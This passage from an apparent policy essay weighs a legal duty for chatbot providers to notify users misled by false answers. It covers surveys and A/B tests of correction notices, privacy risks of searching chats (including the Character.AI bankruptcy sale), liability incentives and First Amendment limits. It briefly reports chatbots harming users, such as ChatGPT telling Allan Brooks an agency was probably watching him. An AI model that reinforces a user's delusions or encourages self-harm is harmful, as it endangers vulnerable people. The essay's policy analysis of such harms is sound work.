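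Some weeks later, the provider should ask a random sample of the affected users what they would tell a relative to take with iron tablets. The sample must be drawn from everyone who received the error, including those who never opened the notice, because surveying only those who read it would overstate how well it worked. The provider could estimate how much the error still influences users by asking the same question of similar users who originally received the right answer.

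The provider could also learn which of two notices works better while still sending everyone a correction. A random half of the affected users might get a notice that only withdraws the claim and names the right drink, while the other half also get the explanation about calcium. If the first group did worse in the later survey, the provider could send them the fuller version and use it from the start next time.

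This procedure suits a factual error that many people received, but it fits the attorneys general's main concern less well. The cases in their letter include suicides and psychosis, and a provider can't simply send a correction to someone in a delusional state. ChatGPT had told Allan Brooks that a security agency was probably watching him, so a message revealing that OpenAI had searched his conversations might have seemed to confirm it. Clinicians would have to help design such messages, and no study has tested what the messages should say. The attorneys general also ask companies to publish a protocol for when they will report worrying conversations to mental health professionals. Reporting may be a better route for the most serious cases.

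### Searching private conversations

The provider can find the woman only by searching what many other people typed in confidence. The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company whose owner was among the 13 that received the letter, shows why people might object to such records existing. Its chats include users' discussions of their mental health and relationships, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company planned a 1 December 2026 auction of the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Another coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the plan, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

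A provider can answer part of the objection by searching automatically for one specific claim, showing staff only the short passages they need to check, and letting users opt out of such searches. The search reveals little that the provider doesn't already store, so the storage is the greater danger. Providers could use a duty to notify as an excuse to keep conversations longer, and regulators would have to forbid that. Providers would then be unable to find some misled users who had deleted their chats, but that seems acceptable for the sake of letting users delete them.

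The bankruptcy also raises the question of who must notify users if a company fails or sells its product. The letter leaves this open, and the duty might pass to nobody. A court approving the sale could require the buyer to send any notices still owed, but the buyer would then need the chats that the attorneys general wanted to protect.

### Alarming people and spreading the claim

Some recipients will never have believed the false answer. A specific notice should do them little harm, since it confirms that they were right. A broad message about unreliable answers is riskier because it could lead users to doubt good advice, including advice to keep taking a medicine. In the experiment by Szpitalak and colleagues, a warning seems to have made some people doubt accurate memories in a similar way. The best protection is to name the exact claim and say which advice still stands.

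There is less reason to worry that a notice would spread the falsehood. Nearly everyone who correctly receives the notice has already read the claim, so it would be new mainly to people whom the search flagged by mistake. Even among them, the backfire that researchers once feared is unlikely.

### Lawsuits and ignored notices

A company's lawyers might well oppose a notice that admits a specific error, because an injured user could quote it in court. With at least eight states already suing, OpenAI has a reason to prefer vague wording. New York's proposed exemption could change that incentive by reducing the company's liability if it corrects an error promptly. The exemption would work better if it also protected a company that found an error itself and told users before anyone complained. Such protection shouldn't cover harm that the correction came too late to prevent, or the woman would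 have no claim for months of wasted tablets.

A duty that begins when a company detects harmful outputs gives the company a reason not to look for them. The letter's other safeguards partly address this. Independent auditors could search samples of conversations, and regulators could ask each company how many users it has notified directly, a question included in the Georgetown Law brief. An answer of zero would be hard to believe from a company with hundreds of millions of users.

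The duty's breadth could also create a constitutional problem. EPIC (2026) warned Maryland's legislators that rules for any chatbot output on certain topics would probably be too broad under the First Amendment. It thought states would be safest regulating demonstrably harmful outputs, such as encouragement to commit suicide. This advice concerned restrictions on what chatbots say, and a duty to correct a false statement afterwards may raise different questions. But a duty limited to specific, serious errors would be easier to defend than one covering everything "likely to mislead".

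It would also help with the last objection, that people will ignore the notices. Users who get three messages a month about trivial mistakes will learn to dismiss them, and may then dismiss the one about their medicine. For a serious error, the assistant could require the user to acknowledge the correction before continuing, as the conspiracy experiment did with its written disclosure. It could also bring up the error when the subject next arises, when the user is most likely to need the right answer. Neither method reaches someone who has stopped using the product, so for a dangerous error the provider would have to try email and perhaps a public announcement.
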